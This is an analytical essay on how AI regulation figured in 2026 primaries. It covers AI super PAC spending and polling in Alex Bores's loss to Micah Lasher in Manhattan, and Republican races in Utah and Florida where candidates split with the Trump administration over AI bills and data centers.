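In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, and groups that want stronger AI rules spent more than twice as much to help him. On June 23, 2026, he lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly, by 38.9% to 34.9%.

Bores put AI regulation closer to the center of his campaign than any other candidate in the 2026 primaries, and his race was the first to draw both AI networks into a fight over the same candidate. But Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law, so Democrats in the district could not choose between regulation and no regulation. That weakens both sides' claims about what the result proved.

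### Leading the Future's first target

Bores, 35, worked for the data company Palantir from 2014 to 2019, first as a data scientist and finally as head of its work with the federal government, according to The American Prospect. He joined the Assembly in 2023, representing part of the Upper East Side, and sponsored the RAISE Act there. In September 2025 Jerry Nadler, who had served in the House since 1992, said he would retire, and Bores entered the race for his seat the next month.

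On November 17, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). Bores (2026) wrote that he had learned of this in a phone call the day before. Leading the Future first promised to spend "millions" and three weeks later raised that to at least $10 million.

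Bores treated the attack as free publicity. In a reply that Common Dreams quoted, he said that if the donors feared lawmakers who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves." The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns for tighter rules on tech companies, said the same day that the attacks strengthened his reputation as a champion of AI safety. Before any voter had seen an ad, then, Bores's allies were already claiming that the attacks had backfired.

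The Verge Today reported that Bores and his staff had repeatedly said they never planned to center the campaign on AI safety, and that the feuding super PACs had pushed the AI safety label onto him. By June, though, AI regulation was a centerpiece of his own ads, interviews and social media posts. Some of AI's prominence in the race came from the people trying to defeat him.

### The ads move from AI to deportations

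Leading the Future's first ad, in December, was about AI. The network argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", WYSU reported. Think Big, the network's super PAC for Democratic races, spent nearly $120,000 on the ad.

In January Think Big spent $326,000 on an ad accusing Bores of having made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir from technology that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used for deportations. "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that," the narrator said, according to Wright in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. Bores's lawyers demanded that Think Big and the television stations stop running the ad.

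According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), Bores's time at Palantir overlapped with its ICE contract, but he said he had never worked on that contract and had declined to add immigration work to one with the Justice Department. He also said he had left because of the company's work for ICE. That claim is less clear-cut, because people inside and outside Palantir had been calling on it to drop the contract well before he left (City & State, 2026).

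Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told City & State that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican super PAC, not to Think Big. Five current and former Palantir employees told Fast Company that they saw the ads as opportunistic (*A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*).

A fundraising appeal for Bores, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, claimed that the network left AI out of its ads because its position was "wildly unpopular". The December ad contradicts this, but the later ones are consistent with it. If Leading the Future had found that Manhattan Democrats disliked state AI laws, it would have had good reason to keep raising them in its ads. Its switch to ICE suggests its strategists thought opposing AI regulation would win few votes, though supporting it might not have won many either.

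### Counter-spending and a dozen weeks of polls

Nadler endorsed Lasher on February 9, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*. Lasher had worked for Nadler almost a decade earlier and represented part of the Upper West Side, Nadler's political base.

Public First began supporting Bores the same month. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* put the spending against him at $1.1 million by then, and TechCrunch's *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC* put Public First's opening effort at $450,000. By early March, spending had reached $1.95 million against him and $602,208 for him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

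Each network gave Transformer a poll that seemed to show its ads working. Public First's poll had Bores first, with 20%. Leading the Future's had him at 11%, far behind Jack Schlossberg, a social media commentator and grandson of President John F. Kennedy. A poll for George Conway, a former Republican running on a promise to impeach President Trump, also had Bores at 11%.

The sponsors of two later polls had no candidate in the race. Emerson College Polling surveyed the district in May for the television station PIX11. AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans, commissioned a survey of Democrats aged 50 and over.

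| Sponsor | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | February 22–25 | 300 likely voters | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Public First Action | February 26–27 | 608 likely voters | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| Conway's campaign | February 25–March 2 | 500 likely voters | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
| PIX11 (Emerson) | May 16–17 | 425 likely voters | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
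| AARP (Siena) | May 27–June 1 | 416 Democrats aged 50+ | 21% | 32% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| *Primary result* | June 23 | 107,890 ballots | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% | – |

The polls in the first three rows were taken within days of one another, so real changes in opinion cannot explain why their results differ. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because with samples of 300 and 608, random error would rarely produce a gap of nine points for Bores and 13 for Lasher. The firms probably chose their samples differently or described the candidates differently, and each sponsor had a reason to publish numbers that suited it. The two AI networks' polls are therefore close to useless as evidence of whether the ads were working.

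AARP's poll also asked which of 11 issues mattered most to people's vote in the primary. Threats to democracy came first with 49%, followed by prices (9%) and jobs and the economy (8%). AI was not among the 11, and people could not volunteer another issue, so the poll doesn't show how many would have chosen it. But a candidate who wanted to talk about AI was competing with an issue that nearly half of the older Democrats put first, and that seems to be largely about Trump.

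### The June debates

The first question in the first televised debate, on June 4, was how the candidates would protect jobs from AI, and Lasher used it to attack Bores. Lasher said he had voted consistently to regulate AI and was the one "not backed by any of the big AI companies". Schlossberg asked whether the people writing the rules would be "in the pocket of the AI industry". Lasher also brought up a super PAC that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had funded to help Bores. After the debate, Lasher told reporters that Bores was "perpetrating a fraud on the voters". Bores replied that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won. City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* reported that Conway called the attacks a "triangular firing squad".

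Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores. In its ad, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. Of the two ads supporting him, one featured a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC "funded by Trump's megadonors", and the other presented him as a champion of the working class.

By this point AI investors were paying for ads that criticized Bores for having corporate backers. Vlasto was blunter, telling The Verge Today that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic", its investors and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risk from AI.

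Lasher, Schlossberg, Bores and an AI-funded super PAC all claimed to oppose the AI industry's influence. By June, a viewer who wanted AI regulated needed some effort to tell which candidate was closest to their own view.

The robotic-voice ad was probably good politics. Many Democrats were preoccupied with threats to democracy, so tying the attacks on Bores to Trump's donors made AI part of a subject they already cared about. But the ad also makes the votes harder to interpret, because someone it won over may have been voting against Trump without having any particular view on incident reports.

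### The result and the money

Lasher received 41,940 votes and Bores 37,637, a margin of 4,303. Schlossberg, who had led in several winter polls, came third with 11,719. Nina Schwalbe, a public health expert, got 7,819, and Conway 6,588.

In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores said in a statement that the AI "oligarchs" had tried to make people afraid to stand up to them but had instead learned "how ready people are to push back".

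Reported totals for AI money in the race range from $15 million to more than $40 million. Most of these totals are compatible because they count different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the two main networks. Other figures add Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, which spent $3.3 million, and smaller groups such as Dream NYC, which started with a large donation from one Anthropic employee.

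| Amount | For or against Bores | Groups counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | Against | Leading the Future's network | NOTUS |
| $13 million | For | Public First's network | NOTUS |
| $19 million | For | All super PACs favoring AI safeguards | Rogelberg |
| $23 million | Both | Groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic | WYSU |
| $27 million | Both | The $8 million and the $19 million | Rogelberg |
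| $29 million | Both | All AI and tech groups | WYSU |

If $8 million of the $23 million was spent against Bores, groups linked to Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. That is more than Public First's $13 million, presumably because it includes groups like Dream NYC, and less than the $19 million figure, which also includes Larsen's money. A photo caption in WYSU's article gives $15 million as the total for both sides, apparently left over from an earlier version.

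Bores said in a statement that over $10 million was spent against him, which is closer to Leading the Future's pledge than to the filings. Lawfare gives the highest figure, "more than $40 million" in AI-industry and AI-safety money, without a breakdown. It may have included the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent on Lasher, which was not AI money. Adding that to WYSU's $29 million gives about $39 million.

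AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him. But Bloomberg spent $10 million for Lasher, which together with the $8 million spent against Bores comes to about $18 million, nearly as much as the $19 million spent on Bores's side.

Outside spending for Lasher also came earlier than spending for Bores. By the June 4 debate, City & State had counted more than $7.5 million for Lasher, $6.3 million for Bores and $4.1 million against Bores. That was three-quarters of the eventual total for Lasher, about a third of the total for Bores and about half of the total against him. The rest came in the last three weeks, which included early voting.

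Together, the AI groups spent about $250 per ballot cast. Money alone did not determine the order of finish. Conway's own campaign had raised $6.6 million by early June, more than any other candidate's and two and a half times as much as Lasher's, but he came fifth.

### Two supporters of the same law

When a reporter asked Bores for a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed, he could not name one. On AI, they came closest to differing over data centers. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that Lasher supported a moratorium on building them. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reported early in the year that Bores had talked about regulating them. Lasher may have been the stricter candidate for voters whose main complaint about AI was data centers.

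On what political scientists call a valence issue, all the candidates want the same thing, and voters have to judge who will do the most about it. Bores could point to his engineering background, his work on the bill and the enemies it had made him. Lasher could say that he had voted for the same law and owed the AI companies nothing. A Democrat who cared most about AI could reasonably have chosen either candidate.

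Bores and Lasher, the two leading candidates, held nearly the same positions on AI, so few people could choose between them on that issue. Together they won 74% of the vote. Both had sponsored the RAISE Act, but their combined share is weak evidence of support for it, because hardly any voters were offered a serious candidate who opposed it.

The race could test only whether being the leading champion of AI regulation wins more votes than merely supporting it. Adam Kovacevich of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg he thought the Public First network had spent money on the race so it could say it had put "a vocal AI regulation champion" in Congress. He considered the race a failure for Leading the Future too, because the group helped defeat one supporter of AI regulation and another won.

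On the eve of the vote, Public First's Brad Carson told NOTUS that even a loss by a "very narrow margin" would prove that AI regulation had political support. In the same interview he warned against "reading too much" into the result. The warning was sounder. The four-point loss shows that a candidate can run on AI, with $19 million of help, and come close. To tell whether the issue won Bores votes, we would need to know how close he would have come as an ordinary East Side assemblyman who had also voted for the RAISE Act, and nobody knows that.

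### Did the attacks backfire?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against its attack ads had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. Several reporters made similar but weaker claims. WYSU wrote that the many ads, mailers and texts appeared mainly to have raised Bores's profile, and *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) described a surge in his popularity after the attacks began.

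The polling evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The earliest published poll with the main candidates dates from February 4–9, more than two months after Leading the Future named Bores as a target and after its first two ads. It had Bores at 9% and Lasher at 8%, and Lasher finished with 39% without any AI super PAC attacking him. In a crowded primary where a third of voters are undecided, serious candidates tend to rise as the election approaches, as both did. Bores's rise needs a special explanation only if it was faster than it would otherwise have been.

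Polls by the same firm at different times are a better guide, because the methods probably stayed about the same, but they differ on whether Bores gained more than Lasher in the spring. In polls by the firm GQR, Bores rose 15 points, from 11% around the end of February to 26% in mid-May, while Lasher rose 12. In Hart Research's polls, Bores rose two points, from 19% in March to 21% in May, while Lasher rose six.

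Still, the attacks probably helped him at least a little. Few state legislators get national coverage for running in a crowded House primary, and much of Bores's coverage was about the attacks. They also brought in money. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes another wing of Silicon Valley coming to his aid after Leading the Future attacked him. The attacks therefore probably prompted a good part of the $19 million spent in support of him.

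If the attacks on Bores backfired, they could have done so in two ways. Voters may have learned that AI investors were attacking him, resented it and moved toward him. Worry about AI would then have helped win him votes, along with hostility to rich donors. Or the attacks may have drawn in a different kind of rich donor, who bought ads presenting Bores as a friend of the working class. Those ads could have won over voters who didn't care about AI at all. There is good evidence that these donors spent the money, but little that voters resented the attacks.

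Carson credited AI itself, telling NOTUS that it had "propelled Alex to the forefront of this race". But in March he had told Transformer that Bores was leading because of the $2 million smear. That lead was one point in Public First's own poll.

### Did they cost him the seat?

The opposite reading is that Leading the Future's spending worked. Bores would have won if about 2,150 Lasher voters had switched to him, and the Palantir ads gave Democrats a reason to oppose Bores that had nothing to do with AI. The association with Palantir was probably especially damaging in a district where most of the candidates wanted to abolish ICE.

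These two readings can be reconciled if Bird and Peress's finding about attack ads in presidential primaries also holds in House races. The winter ads could have helped Bores when few people knew him, and the June ads could have hurt him once he was a front-runner. About half of the spending against him came in that last stretch.

The late polls do not show much damage to Bores, though. Lasher led by two points in Emerson's May poll and won by four, a change well within the margin of error. But Bores's supporters were also spending most heavily in those weeks, and their ads could have offset the effect of Think Big's.

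Leading the Future said surprisingly little about the result. When Axios asked about the defeat, Vlasto said that the organization would continue to back candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin said of this response, "I think they know they were not responsible for it." Calvin may be right, since a group that wants politicians to fear it has good reason to claim a victory. But celebrating would also have been awkward, because the winner had just told both AI companies to leave him alone and had co-sponsored the bill that started the dispute.

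The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory, arguing that a race that should have been "sleepy" had become national news and would make voters think more about AI in November. Carson called it a "tactical defeat" for his own side. Neither remark is evidence about why people in Manhattan voted as they did.

Even if the ads made Bores lose, that would not be evidence that AI regulation is unpopular. A voter who rejected him over ICE might have supported all of the RAISE Act, and could vote for Lasher without giving it up.

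### Anthropic's money as a liability

Bores's opponents clearly saw his backers as a weakness. Lasher brought them up in the first 30 seconds of his first debate answer, and Think Big mentioned them in an ad.

No pollster seems to have published a result on whether the money bothered the district's voters, so the evidence is indirect. Between Emerson's May poll and the primary, when Bores's backers spent the most and drew the most criticism, Bores gained about 15 points and Lasher about 17. Schlossberg, who had attacked the money as hard as anyone, stayed at 11%. The criticism does not seem to have made Bores's support collapse, although he might have gained more without it. In North Carolina, Valerie Foushee had won by one point after facing similar attacks.

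The more likely harm was to his message. City & State observed that the attacks targeted the idea that Bores was the candidate who would stand up to Big Tech. Before February he could say simply that AI billionaires opposed him because he had regulated them. Afterward he had to explain why money connected to Anthropic was different from money connected to OpenAI, and to follow that, voters had to know something about the two companies' views on state law and federal preemption. When NOTUS asked him about Public First's spending, he answered, "My record here is clear," and went on to his AI law. That was a fair answer for people who already knew his record, but others had heard Lasher say that he too had voted for regulation, without the money.

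So the groups that wanted to reward Bores for championing AI safety may have made it harder for voters to see that he championed it. But he could hardly have done without their ads, because he would have had less than $4 million of his own against $8 million of attacks and $10 million in support of Lasher.

### Nadler's district

The fourth explanation has little to do with AI. Lasher had the support of the governor, a former mayor for whom he had once worked, and the retiring congressman, Nadler. He also came from the West Side, which had sent Nadler to Congress. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* described it as predictable that the race came down to an assemblyman from the West Side and one from the East Side. In 2022, after redistricting put both sides in one district, Nadler beat Carolyn Maloney, who represented the East Side.

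People used this explanation to predict the result, which counts in its favor. Transformer noted in early March that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, had Lasher well ahead. At that time the AI networks had spent $2.55 million, less than a tenth of their eventual total, and two of the three polls had Lasher at 11% or lower. The bettors evidently expected endorsements and local organization to matter once people started paying attention. Rogelberg also reported that Lasher had been the expected winner.

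Nadler's endorsement did not produce an immediate surge for Lasher. The polling firm whose late February numbers match Leading the Future's poll had him at 8% just before or around the endorsement and 6% two weeks later, though with 300 people in each sample, the polls could have missed a gain of a few points. Voters may have needed Bloomberg's $10 million to hear about the endorsement. Endorsements from famous Democrats also had limited effect in this race, as Nancy Pelosi's endorsement of Schlossberg showed.

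The precinct results only partly fit the explanation that people voted for their neighbor. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected. But he also won many precincts on the Upper East Side that observers had expected to go to Bores, whose Assembly district is there and who had Maloney's endorsement. Bores did best in areas with younger residents, such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

Age may explain the vote better than which side of the park people live on. Lasher led by 11 points among the Democrats over 50 whom AARP surveyed but won by four overall, which suggests that Bores did better among younger voters. However, Emerson found that both candidates drew support across age groups and that the split by gender was sharper. Men preferred Bores by 27% to 19%, while women preferred Lasher by 24% to 15%.

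In Fox's national poll, older voters were more likely than younger ones to call federal action on AI urgent, but in Manhattan, neighborhoods with older residents leaned toward Lasher. This suggests that worry about AI was not the main reason people voted for Bores. The evidence is weak, though, because older Democrats had been voting for Nadler for decades and may have trusted his choice, and because younger people worry more about AI taking jobs.

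Before the vote, Bores told NOTUS how he thought that concern would reach the ballot. "When someone's kid becomes obsessed or enamored with an AI chatbot", he said, the parent sees a problem to solve and not a political issue. A month after losing, he discussed what voters had told him about AI with two Lawfare editors in an interview for *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026). Such conversations can show which worries people bring up, but they are a poor way to estimate how many votes those worries affect, because people who approach a politician known for AI are more likely than their neighbors to want to talk about it.

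Of the four explanations, local ties and endorsements are the best supported. They account for Lasher's rise from a low base, and forecasters relied on similar factors before most of the ads ran. In a four-point race, though, the Palantir ads, the Anthropic money or Bloomberg's check could still have made the difference. Kovacevich, looking back, told Rogelberg that he was "not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters". This primary is not strong evidence for or against his view, because both leading candidates had put their names to the same AI law.

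## Republican primaries in Utah and Florida: AI regulation and party loyalty

On June 23, 2026, the day Alex Bores lost in Manhattan, Republicans in the Salt Lake City suburbs nominated State Representative Doug Fiefia for the Utah Senate with 69.5% of the vote. Four months earlier, the White House had written to the legislature that it was "categorically opposed" to his AI bill.

A Republican who wants strict AI rules may have to disagree with President Trump, the leader of their own party, while a Democrat can campaign for the rules and against Trump at the same time. Some voters who like the rules may also like Trump more. Three Republican primaries offer evidence on how such voters choose: Fiefia's primary, a US House primary in Utah held the same day, and Florida's August primary for governor.

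### White House pressure on state legislators

Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required developers of frontier AI models to publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported safety concerns. It resembled California's SB 53 in both respects. A Utah House committee passed HB 286 unanimously.

On February 12 the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader its letter calling the bill "unfixable". According to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026), officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without proposing changes that would make it acceptable. The bill died soon afterward.

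Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had a similar experience with his "AI Bill of Rights", which included parental controls on minors' use of AI and a ban on using people's likenesses without permission. The state Senate passed it, but House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Trump ally, blocked it. NBC News reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, and Taylor Budowich, a former administration official, had both told state officials they opposed the plan. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) described DeSantis's second attempt, in an April special session, which also failed. Riccardi's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri also stalled because of the administration's resistance.

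Some Republicans objected publicly. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, argued that states should lead on AI policy (KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026)), and more than 50 Republican state lawmakers asked Trump to stop the pressure (*GOP state lawmakers urge White House to halt efforts* (2026)). HB 286 and DeSantis's plan still failed. Party loyalty can therefore limit AI regulation even if it changes no primary votes, because legislators may drop a bill before voters can reward anyone for it.

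### Doug Fiefia and Dan McCay

Fiefia had managed a team at Google that helped companies use an early AI model, and he made AI a centerpiece of his Senate campaign. In April, Riccardi watched him meet a dozen Republican activists. They discussed dwindling water supplies, fraud by illegal immigrants and chemtrail conspiracy theories, but Fiefia wanted to start with AI. When someone asked about defying the administration, he said he agreed with Trump on much of tax policy but not on AI. Axios reported that he also campaigned against AI super PACs and the money of "tech oligarchs".

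His opponent, State Senator Dan McCay, told Riccardi that it was a good thing HB 286 had died. McCay said it "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business" and that he distrusted anyone "trying to scare society into regulations". Unlike Democrats in San Francisco and Manhattan, Republicans in the district could therefore choose between a leading candidate who wanted an AI safety law and one who didn't.

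Fiefia won by 7,038 votes to 3,088, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). Only about 35% of active registered Republicans voted in the Utah districts that held primaries, and only 29% did in Salt Lake County, where nearly all the votes in this race were cast.

AI is unlikely to have decided the race, because the margin was so large. McCay would have won only if 1,976 of Fiefia's voters (28%) had chosen him instead, so AI would have to be the reason more than a quarter of them voted for Fiefia. Few issues have that much influence, and voters in this district had other reasons to replace their senator.

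In the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), McCay blamed his loss on high prices, rising property taxes and a bill he had sponsored giving about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, outside his district. Spencer Stokes, a veteran lobbyist, thought McCay had also lost conservatives by pushing to change the state flag. Fiefia said the issues he heard about most often were affordability, "smart growth" and protecting children online.

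Only the last of these has much to do with AI, and it is the part of Fiefia's record that conflicts least with Trump's position. The White House's proposal for a federal law would let states keep some rules that protect children. A parent could vote for Fiefia because they want chatbots kept away from their children, without disagreeing with the president or having any opinion on safety plans for frontier models.

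Trump also seems to have stayed out of the race. The White House had fought a bill, and many of the district's voters may never have heard about its letter. Fiefia's victory is good evidence that a Republican can defy the administration on AI and still win a local primary. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if Trump asked Republicans to vote against that candidate.

### Blake Moore, Karianne Lisonbee and the Stratos data center

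Trump endorsed Representative Blake Moore, a member of the House Republican leadership, in Utah's 2nd Congressional District. In the last weeks of the campaign, Moore's challenger, State Representative Karianne Lisonbee, tried to make the race about Stratos, a data center project planned for 20,000 acres of rural Box Elder County.

Lisonbee opposed the Stratos project. Moore praised its potential benefits for the economy and national security but wanted local residents to have more say, and he took no firm position on it. Semafor reported that Moore accused Lisonbee of having supported, as a legislator, the state agency involved in the project. Lisonbee doubted that Washington should regulate data centers at all, so a vote for her expressed opposition to Stratos more than support for federal AI rules.

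Moore won by 52,673 votes to 40,271 (56.7% to 43.3%). This result suggests the opposite of Fiefia's, because the candidate who campaigned on an AI-related grievance lost to one Trump supported.

The county results give some idea of how much the Stratos data center mattered. Lisonbee won Box Elder by 59 votes, with 50.3%, and lost the other four counties, where she averaged 42.6%. If Stratos caused the whole gap of almost eight points, it gained her about 720 votes in Box Elder, but she lost the district by more than 12,000. Stratos may have won her votes elsewhere too, since people in neighboring counties also worried about water and electricity. But she won only 40.5% in Cache County, which borders Box Elder. Opposition seems to have been strongest among people who lived next to the project site, and they were a small share of the district's voters.

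Incumbency explains a good deal of Moore's win. Only four of the more than 200 House Republicans had lost primaries in 2026 by August 18, according to The Week's *GOP voters reject Florida’s Mills, other Trump picks*. Moore entered June with more than 30 times as much cash as Lisonbee. She had beaten him easily at the state party convention, but he had also lost at the 2024 convention and then won that year's primary comfortably. Moore told Utah News Dispatch (2026) that his own polling had predicted roughly the final margin.

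But McCay lost his seat that day, and so did another incumbent, Utah Senate President Stuart Adams, who got 34% against two challengers. Adams chaired the state authority that had cleared the way for Stratos and limited its taxes. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) attributed his defeat partly to the project, as did many local analysts. Mason Hughes, whose firm knocked on doors for the winner, Stephanie Hollist, told the Salt Lake Tribune that voters at first asked what kind of Republican she was, but mostly asked whether she was corrupt after the project's approval became news.

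Adams's district lies almost entirely in Davis County, where Moore won 57% on the same day. Some of the same people probably voted against Adams and for Moore. The most likely reason is that Adams had helped approve the data center, while Moore, who as a member of Congress had no vote on Stratos, had only declined to oppose it. Voters seem more willing to punish a politician for a decision than for a lukewarm statement.

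Moore also had weaknesses unrelated to AI. Deseret News (2026) reported that Lisonbee attacked him for living outside the district and for his long support of Utah's independent redistricting commission. Many Republicans blamed the redistricting effort for a new map that would likely lose the party a House seat. Another Republican incumbent, Celeste Maloy, won by nearly two to one in the 3rd District, with just under $1 million in ads from a group that Anthropic helps fund. Moore's weaker showing may reflect some anger about Stratos, but redistricting could explain the difference just as well.

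### Byron Donalds and the Florida primary for governor

Representative Byron Donalds had Trump's endorsement early in the race to succeed DeSantis, and he built his campaign around it. In February, when a University of North Florida poll told likely Republican voters about the endorsement, 47% supported Donalds. Casey DeSantis, the governor's wife, came second with 12%, though she wasn't running (Perry, 2026, *Florida GOP voters say a DeSantis endorsement for governor would mean more*).

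On June 1 Donalds said he had "a slight disagreement" with Trump on AI policy. He thought states should take the lead in writing the rules, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026). He wanted Florida to protect people's names, images and likenesses, and promised to revisit DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. In *Tech ‘got spanked’ in this week’s primaries*, Mui, Gardiner and colleagues (2026) called this "a stunning turnaround" and wrote that Donalds had made AI the top issue on which he would break with Trump.

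Donalds's break with Trump was smaller than that suggests. He sympathized with Trump's reason for wanting a federal framework, which Donalds described as keeping California from leading the way. He argued mainly that Congress was too slow. He had also endorsed a light-touch federal standard in private conversations and questionnaires, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026). In August his wife, the activist Erika Donalds, said on television that Washington should "get out of the way" of AI companies.

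Both AI networks saw reasons in this record to support Donalds. Leading the Future promised in February to spend $5 million on him, and Public First began supporting him in mid-July. By the day before the primary, each had spent more than $2 million on ads for him. Leading the Future's ads promoted Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI. Public First's ad praised Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI. Together, the ads presented him as Trump's choice and as someone who would resist Washington on AI, so a Republican who wanted both could vote for him.

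His three main rivals emphasized data centers more than preemption. Ballotpedia's *A look at Florida's GOP gubernatorial primary candidates' different backgrounds* (2026) describes their positions. James Fishback, an investor, wanted to ban data centers in all 67 counties. Paul Renner, a former speaker of the Florida House, wanted a moratorium of one or two years. Lieutenant Governor Jay Collins said the state could not ban data centers but should regulate them, while Donalds supported building them responsibly.

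Much of the July 2 debate, which Donalds skipped, was about data centers. Renner and Fishback spent some of it attacking Collins. Renner accused him of sponsoring a bill in 2025 to give data centers "permanent tax incentives", a claim Putterman (2026) rated half true. DeSantis had already addressed part of the issue in May by signing a law that made large data centers pay their own energy and water costs (Fortune, 2026).

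Donalds won on August 18 with 48%. Collins got 25%, Fishback 10% and Renner 9%, according to Roher (2026), in *Donalds, Jolly win governor primaries, will face off in general election*. Fishback and Renner, who both wanted to stop data centers at least temporarily, won 19% together. In a July poll by the James Madison Institute (2026), a Florida think tank, 49% of the state's registered voters opposed efforts to attract data centers and 40% supported them. The poll included Democrats and independents, but even if Republicans were much less hostile, many Republican voters who disliked data centers must have chosen Donalds or Collins.

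There is little sign that Donalds lost support for disagreeing with Trump on AI preemption. He had 54% in polls reported in May (Costeines (2026), in *Fabrizio, Lee & Associates Poll*) and on June 11 (Costeines (2026), in *AIF POLL*). A third firm had him at 43% in mid-July, with 31% undecided. The drop may not be real, because three different firms ran these polls. Even if it is, AI preemption is an unlikely cause. None of his main rivals seems to have run as a defender of Trump's position, so Republicans annoyed with Donalds for breaking with Trump on AI had no obvious alternative.

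Agreeing with DeSantis on AI may also have been as safe for Donalds as agreeing with Trump. DeSantis had opposed preemption for months, and Florida Republicans told the University of North Florida's pollsters that his endorsement for governor would mean more to them than Trump's. DeSantis had not endorsed anyone by July.

### Polls that mention Trump's position

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that advocates AI safeguards, commissioned a May 8–10 poll of 750 Republican voters. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 76% supported a plan Trump was reportedly considering, under which the government would test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release. After reading that Trump had called for some safeguards on advanced AI, 89% agreed with him.

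Trump's name was probably not the main reason. In a question that didn't mention him, 85% supported requiring independent audits of advanced AI companies. Respondents were also asked to choose between quotations from two members of his team. Sacks's wish to "let the private sector cook" drew 12%, while 71% preferred Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to keep things safe. Both quotations are slogans, and few people would choose against safety, but the answers show that Republicans did not treat Sacks's view as the party's.

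However, all these questions either presented Trump as supporting safeguards or offered a choice within his administration. Republicans were not asked whether they still wanted a rule after being told that he opposed it. Fiefia's voters would have been in that position if they knew about the White House letter.

Poll questions about preempting state AI laws come closer to a conflict between Republicans' views on AI regulation and their party loyalty. In a 2025 poll for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, Republicans opposed adding a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the budget bill by 50% to 31%. The bill was a Republican priority, so many of them disagreed with at least part of their party. But to act on that disagreement in a primary, they may have to vote against a candidate they otherwise prefer.

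### When voters had to choose between Trump and an AI position

| Race | Trump's role | Stricter candidate | Did voters have to choose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Senate, 18th District | White House opposed Fiefia's bill; no apparent endorsement | Fiefia | Hardly | Fiefia won, 69.5% to 30.5% |
| US House, Utah 2nd | Endorsed Moore | Lisonbee, on data centers | Yes | Moore won, 56.7% to 43.3% |
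| Florida governor | Endorsed Donalds | Fishback and Renner, on data centers | Yes on data centers, no on state AI rules | Donalds won with 48%; Fishback and Renner had 19% together |

The stricter candidate won where Republicans could support the stricter position without voting against Trump's candidate, as in Fiefia's district, and lost where they could not. We would expect this if party loyalty limits how far worry about AI can move Republican votes. But Moore and Donalds were also better known and better funded than their opponents. Susan MacManus, a political scientist at the University of South Florida, told WPTV that name recognition, credibility and Trump's endorsement together had kept Donalds's rivals from gaining ground. With only three races, we cannot tell how much each of these advantages mattered.

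Iowa is a counterexample. Mui and colleagues reported that Zach Lahn, a Republican businessman, beat a Trump-endorsed candidate there on June 2 after calling for a moratorium on data centers and much higher taxes on companies that build them. Lahn's position on data centers may not be why he won, since Trump's candidates sometimes lose for other reasons. On the day Donalds won, Republicans in his congressional district rejected Trump's choice to replace him in the House.

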